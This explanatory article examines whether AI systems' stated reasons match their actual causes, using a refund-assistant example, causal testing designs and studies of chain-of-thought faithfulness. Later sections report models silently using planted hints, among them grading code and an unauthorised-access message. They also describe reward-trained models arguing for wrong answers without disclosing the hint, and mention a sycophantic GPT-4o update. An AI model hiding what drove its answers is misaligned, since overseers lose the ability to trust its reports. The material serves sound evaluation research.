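# Explanation fidelity in AI systems: comparing stated reasons with the operator's judgement and the actual cause

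## Three accounts of why a system's behaviour changed

Explanation fidelity is the degree to which the reason an AI system gives for its behaviour matches another account of that behaviour. The other account can be the operators' judgement or the result of controlled tests that isolate a cause. Fidelity matters most when a system's behaviour changes, because somebody must then decide what to undo, and the system's own explanation is usually the easiest to get.

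Suppose an online shop has an assistant, built on a language model, that handles refund requests. For months it approved small refunds by itself, but now it passes them to staff. Before this change in behaviour, the shop's support team replaced an instruction to approve small refunds that look reasonable with one to check each request carefully. The company that supplies the model also released an update. When a member of the team asks the assistant why it no longer approves these refunds, it cites the new instruction.

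That reply is the *stated reason*. The support team is the *operator*, the people who run the system, instruct it and answer for what it does. The reason the team would give is the *operator's judgement*, and the team has to write it down before reading the assistant's reply, because readers easily adopt a fluent explanation as their own. The *actual cause* is a factor that changes the behaviour when it is added or removed and everything else is held fixed. Nobody in the story has run that test yet, so the cause could be the instruction, the update or the two together.

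Comparing the system's stated reason with the operator's judgement measures *plausibility*, which is how close the system's account comes to the one people would give. Comparing the stated reason with the actual cause measures *faithfulness*. Comparing the operator's judgement with the actual cause shows how reliable that judgement is as a check on the system's explanation. If the support team usually picks the right cause, its agreement with the assistant is some evidence that the assistant's account is true, but agreement from a team that does no better than guessing shows only that the two share an assumption.

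| Stated reason | Operator's judgement | Actual cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | Instruction | Plausible and faithful |
| Instruction | Instruction | Update | Plausible but unfaithful; the operator is wrong too |
| Instruction | Update | Instruction | Faithful, but unconvincing to this operator |
| Instruction | Update | Update | Neither; the operator is right |

When the assistant and the team both blame the instruction but the model update caused the change, nothing in the conversation reveals the error. The team restores the old wording, and the referrals continue. Real cases are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. The new model might refer refunds only under the new wording, in which case the instruction is only part of the cause.

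### What the assistant is made of

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. The strategies the model learns this way are opaque even to its developers, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own Claude models in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

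The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it writes. The refund assistant's prompt consists of the team's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and any order records the shop's software adds. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, on chosen examples or with rewards for preferred outputs. It changes the model's weights, so its effects can appear with any prompt. In the example, the support team changed the prompt and the supplier changed the model.

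A model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this *sampling*, the same request can end in an approval on one run and a referral on the next. The explanations vary as well, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single run therefore cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. The shop can learn very little from one referred refund. A behaviour change is a shift in how often something happens over many comparable requests, and stated reasons also need to be collected more than once.

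### Plausibility, faithfulness and fidelity

The usual reference for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). They credit earlier work for both terms but criticise researchers who conflated them, often without saying which one they had measured. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the judge believes the explanation shows the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

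They further argued that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful: "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each answer, but in fact highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

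The argument about human judgement is weaker when it is applied to an operator looking at a change. The support team knows which line it edited and may know when the supplier's update arrived, while an outside rater knows neither. But the team can know the possible causes without knowing which one changed the behaviour, so the match between the operator's judgement and the actual cause needs to be measured separately.

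Plausibility also depends on who is judging. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a lay reader may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms, while a doctor would spot its flawed reasoning. Researchers often score plausibility by how closely an explanation matches one written by a person, but people explain the same decision differently on ambiguous tasks, so the score depends on whose explanation is used.

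An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59. Anthropic traced which internal features fed into the model's output and found two parallel paths, one computing the answer's rough size and the other its exact last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Most readers would accept that explanation, but it leaves out the computation Anthropic found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it is better evidence that the parallel paths exist than that the model doesn't carry the 1 anywhere.

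Consumer credit supplies the reverse case, in which a faithful reason can look like a mistake. In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must disclose its principal reasons. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on that rule, a lender whose scoring system marked the applicant down for "age of automobile" must give that reason, even though the applicant may not see how it bears on creditworthiness. Someone who reads that they were refused a loan because of an old car could well suspect a clerical error.

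Under the same commentary, the lender may name the factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. Requiring a stated reason to match the actual cause is similarly modest, because the reason can name the right factor and still misdescribe how it worked. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness covers the model's whole reasoning process. How to define "faithful" precisely is still disputed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

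"Fidelity" is used even more loosely. Shanklin and colleagues treat it as a synonym of faithfulness. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) it means agreement with the mechanisms the model used, and in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) it means how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses it to cover both correctness and completeness, and notes that some authors use it only to mean capturing all the information in the model.

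An explanation can have fidelity in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose an analyst at the shop sums up the assistant's behaviour in the rule "it refers every request that arrives after the 3rd of the month", and the rule fits every case. The rule has perfect fidelity as an approximation of the assistant's decisions, but it is worthless as an account of the mechanism if the assistant does not use the date. "Explanation fidelity" is best kept as an umbrella term for a match with the operator's judgement, with the actual cause or with both, and anyone making a particular claim about it has to specify which they mean.

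### Explanations after the answer and reasoning before it

Stated reasons come in two kinds, which can reveal different things. An explanation after the answer is a reply to a question such as "why did you refer this refund?". Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is what a model writes step by step before it answers.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the difference as an order of generation. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the answer, *z* for a later explanation and *r* for reasoning text, and read *p*(*a* | *b*) as the probability of *a* given *b*:

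- Explanation after the answer: the model draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*), then *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*).
- Reasoning before the answer: the model draws *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*), then *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*).

An explanation *z* produced after the answer cannot have influenced it. At best, *z* accurately reconstructs how the model reached the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the reconstruction is accurate, arguing that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about how that process ran.

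A change in behaviour is harder for a system to explain. The refund assistant's prompt contains the rewritten instruction but, unless somebody supplies a record, nothing about the supplier's update or how the earlier version handled refunds. The assistant would probably cite the instruction whether or not it caused the change, so its reply is weak evidence of the cause until somebody runs a test.

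Reasoning text written before an answer is better evidence of the actual cause than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes its answer with that text in view and the text can steer the result. But asking for reasons beforehand may change the decision one wanted explained, and the text may still be incomplete. Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether their reasoning text mentioned using them. A model can use a hint and write out a derivation that never mentions it.

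Systems that take actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a payment, also leave a log of those actions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho et al., 2026) describes reasoning traces as self-reported and notes that they can diverge from what drove the behaviour, especially where the results of such actions dominate later decisions. It recommends tying each stated intention to the logged action and its result. If the refund assistant writes in its reasoning that it checked the order history but the log shows no lookup, the shop can tell that the statement is false without running an experiment. If the log does show the lookup, the stated reason could still be wrong, since the assistant may have opened the record and then decided on other grounds.

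### Who needs the measurement

Developers need to know the actual cause of a change in behaviour to correct faults. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts the search for the cause. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its system prompt called for playful language, so the prompt was an obvious possible cause. The investigators compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with those words.

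The reward explained the habit under the Nerdy prompt but not elsewhere, so OpenAI tracked how often the creatures came up during training, with and without the prompt. As the habit grew with the prompt, it grew by nearly the same proportion without it. This evidence is strong, but it doesn't amount to a controlled test, because OpenAI describes no training run that differed only in that reward. It was enough to show that fixing the prompt would not solve the problem. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often, because its training had begun before anyone found the source.

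An operator may instead have to decide whether to keep an update. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic shipped a new model, Opus 4.7, in its programming tool Claude Code, with a new system-prompt line capping the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the line. Users were already complaining that quality had dropped, and two earlier faults with different schedules made the cause harder to identify. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than before, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Because the older model's score also dropped, the new model could not be the whole explanation. The company withdrew the line and kept the model. The refund shop faces the same choice, and may reject a good update or keep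 a bad one if it trusts the wrong account.

The law sometimes entitles people affected by a decision to a true reason for it. The US credit commentary requires that a lender's reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered". In Europe, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes an Austrian case in which a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position must receive a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied" that lets them understand which of their data were used and how. It ruled that handing over the algorithm is not enough, and suggested telling them how much the result would have changed with different data. Both rules make faithfulness a legal duty for credit decisions, and the European one also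 requires that the person can follow the explanation.

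## Finding the actual cause of a change

The refund shop can find out why its assistant stopped approving small refunds by rebuilding the earlier conditions and altering them one at a time. The procedure has five steps:

1. Confirm that the behaviour changed.
2. List everything that differed between the earlier period and the later one.
3. Restore or remove one difference at a time, and hold everything else fixed.
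4. Run each version many times.
5. Estimate the size of each effect and the uncertainty around it.

### Confirming that behaviour changed

A rise in referrals can come from the customers and not the assistant. After a sale, for example, more people may send in unusual requests. To rule this out, the shop needs a saved set of requests that it can put to both the earlier version and the current one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, compares two versions with a simple drift statistic:

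*D* = Pr[*g*₁(*x*) ≠ *g*₂(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request from the saved set, and *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*) are the outcomes under the two versions, such as "approve" or "refer". *D* is the share of requests whose outcome differs. *D* does not count changes within an outcome, so it would be zero if the second version still approved every refund but paid half as much.

Sampling also inflates *D*. If every request has a 90% chance of approval, two runs of the same unchanged assistant will differ on 18% of requests (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much apparent change is noise. Few studies include one. The closest earlier example Kaplan found is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of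 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which reported that answers from the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

Kaplan also makes changes of known strength to learn how small a shift the test can detect. If shoes make up a tenth of the saved set, the shop could do the same by telling the assistant to refer every request about shoes. A test that misses a change of that size can't support a claim that nothing changed.

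Averages can hide change too. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to the language models Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. To judge single questions, Cacioli used the reliable change index from clinical psychology. It divides a change in score by the standard error of the difference and counts the change as real if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. By that measure, 321 questions improved and 270 got worse. Both counts were higher than shuffling the version labels would normally produce. In a second pair of models, from the Qwen family, the count of worsened questions did not exceed that level, so the evidence for large opposing changes is stronger for Llama. Similarly, a small overall fall in the shop's approvals could combine a large fall for one kind of request with a rise for another.

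### Listing what differed

The rewritten instruction and the model update are obvious entries on the shop's list. Other entries are easier to overlook, such as a setting for how long the model reasons, a tool that returns its data in a new format, or software that trims old messages from the conversation.

In the Claude Code case, the system-prompt line that Anthropic later withdrew was the last of three changes. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. On 26 March it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Together the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and the company at first struggled to distinguish it from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the tool displayed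 reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The operator cannot see some differences. For example, Kaplan points out that suppliers update models without changing their names. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to replies to help developers track such changes, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. This may be a sign of a silent change in infrastructure, as the paper suggests, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

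The shop can restore only what it kept or can still get. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the team can compare the two instructions under the new model but cannot measure the effect of the update. It is therefore worth saving prompts, settings and a large batch of outputs before any update.

### The two-by-two test

With two possible causes, each in an old and a new state, there are four combinations to run. Suppose the shop puts 100 saved requests to each combination and counts the approvals. These figures are invented:

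| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old instruction | 90% | 40% |
| New instruction | 85% | 30% |

Reading along the top row, the update alone costs 50 points. Reading down the left column, the new instruction alone costs 5. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates and *n* is the number of runs in each cell, an approximate 95% interval for the difference between them is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

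For the update, this comes to a drop of 50 points, give or take about 11, so the true drop is probably between 39 and 61 points. For the instruction, it is a drop of 5 points, give or take about 9. The true effect of the instruction might be anywhere from a 14-point drop to a 4-point gain, so the shop cannot distinguish it from zero.

The instruction may still have lowered approvals. A real 5-point fall would matter to customers, but the shop would need about 680 runs per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting one. The assistant was wrong, however, to blame the instruction for the whole change, because restoring the old wording under the new model raises approvals only from 30% to 40%.

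The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the shop ran ten requests ten times each, it would have much less information than 100 independent runs would give, because runs of the same request tend to come out alike. Kaplan therefore treats each question and all its paraphrases as one unit when calculating uncertainty. Kaplan also compares each question with itself across versions, which usually gives a narrower interval than comparing two overall averages.

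### When causes combine

Approvals fell by 60 points in all, from 90% to 30%. How much of that belongs to each cause depends on the order in which the shop applies the edits:

| Order of edits | Due to the update | Due to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Update, then instruction | 50 | 10 |
| Instruction, then update | 55 | 5 |
| Average of both orders | 52.5 | 7.5 |

Game theorists call this kind of average a Shapley value. Shapley values treat the causes evenly and add up to the full 60 points, but they are a convention for dividing the fall and don't predict what any particular repair would do. If the team restored the old instruction and kept the new model, the best estimate is that it would gain 10 points.

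The two orders give different results because the update causes a drop that is 5 points larger under the new instruction than under the old one. This difference is called an interaction. Its interval is about 16 points either way, so the four cells give no good evidence that an interaction exists. Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a single effect because the sampling errors of all four cells add up.

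Interactions between changes can nevertheless be the main cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The post describes no experiment that removed the changes one by one, so this explanation remains an inference. Anthropic likewise blamed its prompt line for harm "in combination with other prompt changes".

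When either of two changes is enough to cause an effect, testing them one at a time can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose the new instruction or the new model alone would have cut approvals from 90% to 30%, and both together also gave 30%. An engineer who restores only the old instruction, then only the old model, sees no improvement either time. The engineer might conclude that neither change matters, even though restoring both would return approvals to 90%.

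Starting from the old system and adding one change at a time would expose both of these causes. But it fails when the harm needs both changes at once, because each looks harmless alone. Removing either change from the current system would then stop the harm, so both kinds of test are worth running. With two changes, the four cells already include both. With ten, a complete grid would need 1,024 cells, while adding each change alone to the old system and removing each alone from the new one needs only 22, counting the two unedited systems. The shorter design can still miss harms that depend on more complex combinations of changes.

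### Fixed decoding or repeated sampling

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word. Researchers call this fixed or greedy decoding, and it appears to remove the need for repeated runs.

A single run at temperature zero can miss real changes and flag unreliable ones. Suppose the assistant's decision is a single word, and the probability of "approve" for some request falls from 95% to 55%. At temperature zero the outcome is still approval, but at the normal setting customers would now be referred almost half the time. Cacioli compared one greedy (temperature-zero) run per question with ten sampled runs, using the two Llama models. The greedy runs showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions where the sampled runs showed a reliable change. Of the 329 questions the greedy runs flagged as changed, 83 (25%) showed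 no reliable change in the sampled runs. These error rates assume the sampled runs are correct. The two procedures also used different temperatures, so part of the disagreement may be a real difference in behaviour between settings.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers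 round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two continuations are almost equally probable, that difference is enough to change which one the model outputs.

The lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, its improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A shop that rents its model from a supplier can't make this repair. It may be able to fix the *seed*, the number that starts the random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed controls only the sampling and leaves the numerical variation in place.

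This matters more when the decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities across several models and types of hardware. It was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so borderline refund decisions are the most affected. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites experiments in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

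Fixed decoding is a reasonable way to screen many possible causes with little compute. To estimate an effect that customers will experience, the shop should sample repeatedly at the temperature it uses for them. It should also alternate between the four cells. If it ran all the old-model cells on Monday and the new-model cells on Tuesday, a server change overnight would look like an effect of the update.

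### Designing the edit

The edits in the shop's main test are easy to make because the old instruction and the old model already existed. Finding out which feature of a *request* influences the assistant is harder, because somebody has to write a version of the request that nobody sent.

The simplest way to find out what changed a model's answer is to insert a single word into the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model answers "to be helpful", but answers "to take credit" when the sentence says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. If decoding is fixed and the prompts are otherwise identical, the inserted word caused the switch. To avoid clumsy sentences, the researchers generated several insertions for each question,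 had a language model rank them for naturalness and kept the top one.

Operators usually want to know how a model reacts to something already in the request, such as the customer's age or the size of the refund, rather than to inserted words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) edits whole concepts. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, proposes other values for each and rewrites the question with one concept changed. The researchers then collect 50 answers to each version. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the younger applicant in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the younger applicant 30% of the time.

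They define a concept's causal effect by comparing the whole distribution of answers before and after the edit. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and *q*(*y*) its probability after the edit, the effect of that edit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ *q*(*y*) ln[*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)]

summed over the possible answers and then averaged over the alternative values of the concept. It is zero when the edit changes nothing. Applied to the refund figures, with the old instruction and old model as the original, the formula gives 0.75 for the update and 0.01 for the instruction. The measure works for questions with many possible answers, where a difference between two approval rates would not. Its drawback is that it has no direction, so the shop would still have to look at the rates to see whether approvals rose or fell. Estimates from small samples are also unstable,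 and Matton and colleagues steady them with a statistical model that assumes related concepts have effects of similar size.

Deleting a concept can give different results from replacing it. One question from the study describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that they could not tell. With the men's wealth deleted, both models often picked the man who had asked for help, which showed that mentioning wealth at all made them more cautious. Swapping the men's wealth tested whether it mattered which man was rich. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was the rich one. The refund team faces the same choice. Deleting the new instruction shows how the assistant behaves with no guidance, while restoring the old one shows the effect of the replacement the team made.

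Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that editing one concept at a time can miss combinations of concepts. When they applied the method to breast cancer records, it also produced medically inconsistent patients. Their own comparisons use pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. These records are plausible because they are real, but when two features differ, it is unclear which one changed the answer. The pairs are therefore better suited to testing prediction than to finding a single cause.

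### Errors in the edit

An edit isolates a cause only if it changes that cause and nothing else. Matton and colleagues publish examples of their own edits that failed. One removed a patient's gender but left "he" and "his" in the text. Another was meant to swap two people's races but also swapped their genders. A third deleted the ultrasound finding of an adnexal mass from a question that still asked about "this adnexal mass". Sometimes the problem was in the list of concepts. For one heart patient, the same words described both the reason for the visit and the symptoms, so nobody could change one without changing the other.

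Unnatural text can itself affect a model's output. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model may refuse to answer a mangled input, and an analyst could mistake the refusal for an effect of the missing information. Conversely, models sometimes still name a review's sentiment after every word that expressed it has been removed, apparently by relying on what they learned in training.

Even a careful edit changes wording and punctuation as well as meaning. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models can respond to differences in spacing or capital letters, and that deleting a comma can change an answer. The shop can measure this sensitivity by testing several rewordings of the old instruction that keep its meaning. If approvals range from 84% to 93% across those versions, a 5-point drop under the new instruction is weak evidence that the change in meaning had an effect.

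Asking for an explanation also changes the input, so the shop should run its four cells without asking for reasons, record each decision, and only then ask the assistant why. If the shop normally asks for reasons before the decision, it should include that request in all four cells, and the results apply to decisions made that way.

The reasoning setting needs the same care. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful, and asked it about other matters, such as whether it would take extra resources for itself. With reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share of the advice grew, but with reasoning on, it answered like a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text appeared to hide roughly half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, though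 Kaplan is less sure of that estimate. A shop that tested its assistant with reasoning on and ran it with reasoning off could miss the change.

### Dependence and mechanism

The two-by-two test shows that replacing the old model with the new one reduces approvals for these requests and settings. That is enough to decide which change to undo, but not to identify what in the update caused the fall. The supplier may have changed many things at once, and only the supplier can test them separately.

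Editing a model's input can show what influences its answer, but not how the model computes it. Cheah and colleagues describe observable influence as a proxy for internal computation, and the proxy can't distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same answers. For example, a model might add two numbers by the schoolbook method or by the parallel paths that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the numbers would confirm that the answer depends on them, but if both methods always gave the correct sum, no such edit could show which one the model used. To find out, researchers have to examine or alter the model's internal activity.

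### Systems that act over many steps

An assistant that only approves or refers makes one decision per request. An *agent* might look up the order, read the refund policy, write to the customer and issue a payment, with each result shaping the next step. Chaduvula and colleagues describe such a run as a trajectory,

(*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T)

in which *s* is the agent's state at each step, *a* the action it takes and *o* what it observes as a result. They argue that an explanation has to cover the whole trajectory, because the run succeeds or fails as a whole.

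In a two-by-two test of an agent, each run should be a complete trajectory from an identical starting point. Suppose the old model opens the order history first and the new one reads the policy first. By the third step the two agents have seen different things, so comparing their third actions no longer holds everything else fixed. The agent also needs simulated tools that reset before each run, since a real payment in one run would change the order record that the next run reads.

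To find where a run starts to go wrong, the team can replay its log up to a chosen step, change one thing there, and let the agent finish many times from that point. The change could be a different lookup result or the removal of one step of the agent's reasoning. Testing single exchanges would not have exposed Anthropic's idle-session bug, because the bug discarded older reasoning turn after turn. The agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

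Researchers can use logs to decide where to intervene. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model check agents' logs for broken rules of behaviour on two benchmarks, one of which consists of airline customer-service tasks. The model was not shown which runs had succeeded. Errors in tracking the state of the task were 2.7 times as common in failed runs, and runs with such errors were 49% less likely to succeed. Standard attribution methods, which score how much each feature contributes to an outcome, identified the kinds of behaviour associated with success overall but could not reliably identify which rule a particular run had broken. The link between tracking errors and failure is still a correlation, because hard tasks could produce both. A causal test would corrupt the tracked state in some runs, leave it intact in otherwise identical ones, and compare the failure rates.

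## Testing whether the stated reason names the cause

An operator who knows which factors change a system's behaviour can check whether the system's explanations name them. In the basic test, the operator adds one factor to the input and records whether the decision changed (*influence*) and whether the explanation cites the factor (*mention*).

Suppose the support team adds "I have been a customer since 2015" to a refund request, and the assistant now approves the refund instead of referring it to staff. An explanation that cites the customer's long history names a factor that affected the decision. If the assistant says only that the refund was small, it has left out what changed the decision, because the amount was the same in both versions of the request.

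The team can compare decisions to find out whether the added words had an influence, but deciding whether an explanation mentions them requires interpreting its text. A program that searches for the words will miss paraphrases and will wrongly count explanations that merely repeat the request. Several recent studies therefore use a second language model as a judge and tell it to count a factor only when the explanation treats it as a reason.

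### Inserted words and planted hints

Two studies from 2023 established the method. In one, Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the added text significantly shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention it.

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted single words or short phrases instead. In one example, a caption described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra. The model had to decide whether the caption supported the statement "A tall person in a suit", contradicted it or left it open. It answered that the caption left the statement open. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is sensible because the man's suit is black. But its explanation,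 "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

Atanasova and colleagues tried inserting random words and also trained a second model to find words that would change the answer. For 31% to 59% of test questions, depending on the model and dataset, they found at least one insertion that changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. Those figures don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because a longer search could find more such words. The researchers acknowledge that an inserted word might change the answer by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence.

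In 2025 Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which write long reasoning text before they answer. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, which was sometimes wrong. The hints took six forms:

- the user's own opinion
- an earlier reply, attributed to the model, that gave the answer
- a visual mark beside the right option in worked examples and beside the hinted option in the question
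- a block of metadata containing the answer
- a snippet of grading code that revealed the answer
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer

To infer whether a model had used a hint, the researchers asked each question with and without the hint and checked whether the model switched to the hinted option. Some switches happen by chance, so the study corrected for them. For instance, if a model switched to the hinted option on 30% of questions and to each other option on 2%, about 2 of the 30 percentage points would probably be due to chance.

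Averaged over the hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the more troubling hints, which included the unauthorised-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hints was substantially longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned them, so the models weren't omitting them for brevity.

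Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude to make more use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and programming problems. The model mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of questions, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

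Anthropic points out that these questions were easy enough for the models to answer without reasoning text. On harder tasks, a model might have to write out the considerations it uses, which would make omissions rarer. But this safeguard may be weakening. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

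### How the rates vary

How often models disclose a hint's influence depends heavily on the hint. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), added a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When this changed DeepSeek R1's answer, the model described the sentence's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Models mention the professor's opinion more often than a stray block of metadata, perhaps because the opinion is more respectable to cite.

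The measured rate at which a model mentions its hints also depends on which model judges the transcripts. An older Claude model and a newer one gave very different rates for the same R1 transcripts. A difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between two studies may therefore come from their use of different judges.

Newer Claude models still follow the hints in these tests, though much less often when the hint is wrong. Anthropic, however, wrote in its reports on these models that they had largely stopped using the hints and that the tests were therefore no longer useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mention them. Several recent models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the summaries may have left out some mentions of the hints.

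In many models, the reasoning mentions the hint more often when the hint is wrong than when it is right. Part of this gap is an artefact. A correct hint can only change the answer to a question that the model first got wrong, and the model would sometimes have got that question right on a second attempt without the hint. In those cases the hint didn't cause the change, so the reasoning need not mention it. Asking each question several times without the hint reduces this error but doesn't remove the gap.

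### Factors that made no difference

A test that checks only whether explanations mention the influential factors is easy to beat. If the assistant copied the whole request into every explanation, it would score perfectly, but the shop would not learn which factors mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that explanations should mention influential factors more often than factors with no influence.

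Suppose the support team makes 100 separate changes to its saved requests. It runs each version enough times to decide whether the change had an influence, then checks whether the assistant's explanation mentions it. These counts are invented:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence** | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| **No influence** | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

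The assistant mentioned 45 of the 55 changes that mattered (82%), but it also mentioned 30 of the 45 changes that made no difference (67%). A mention is therefore weak evidence that a change mattered, which a reader who looked only at the top row would miss. Before reading the explanation, the team would put the chance that a change had an influence at 55%. After seeing the change mentioned, the team should raise that only to 60% (45 out of 75).

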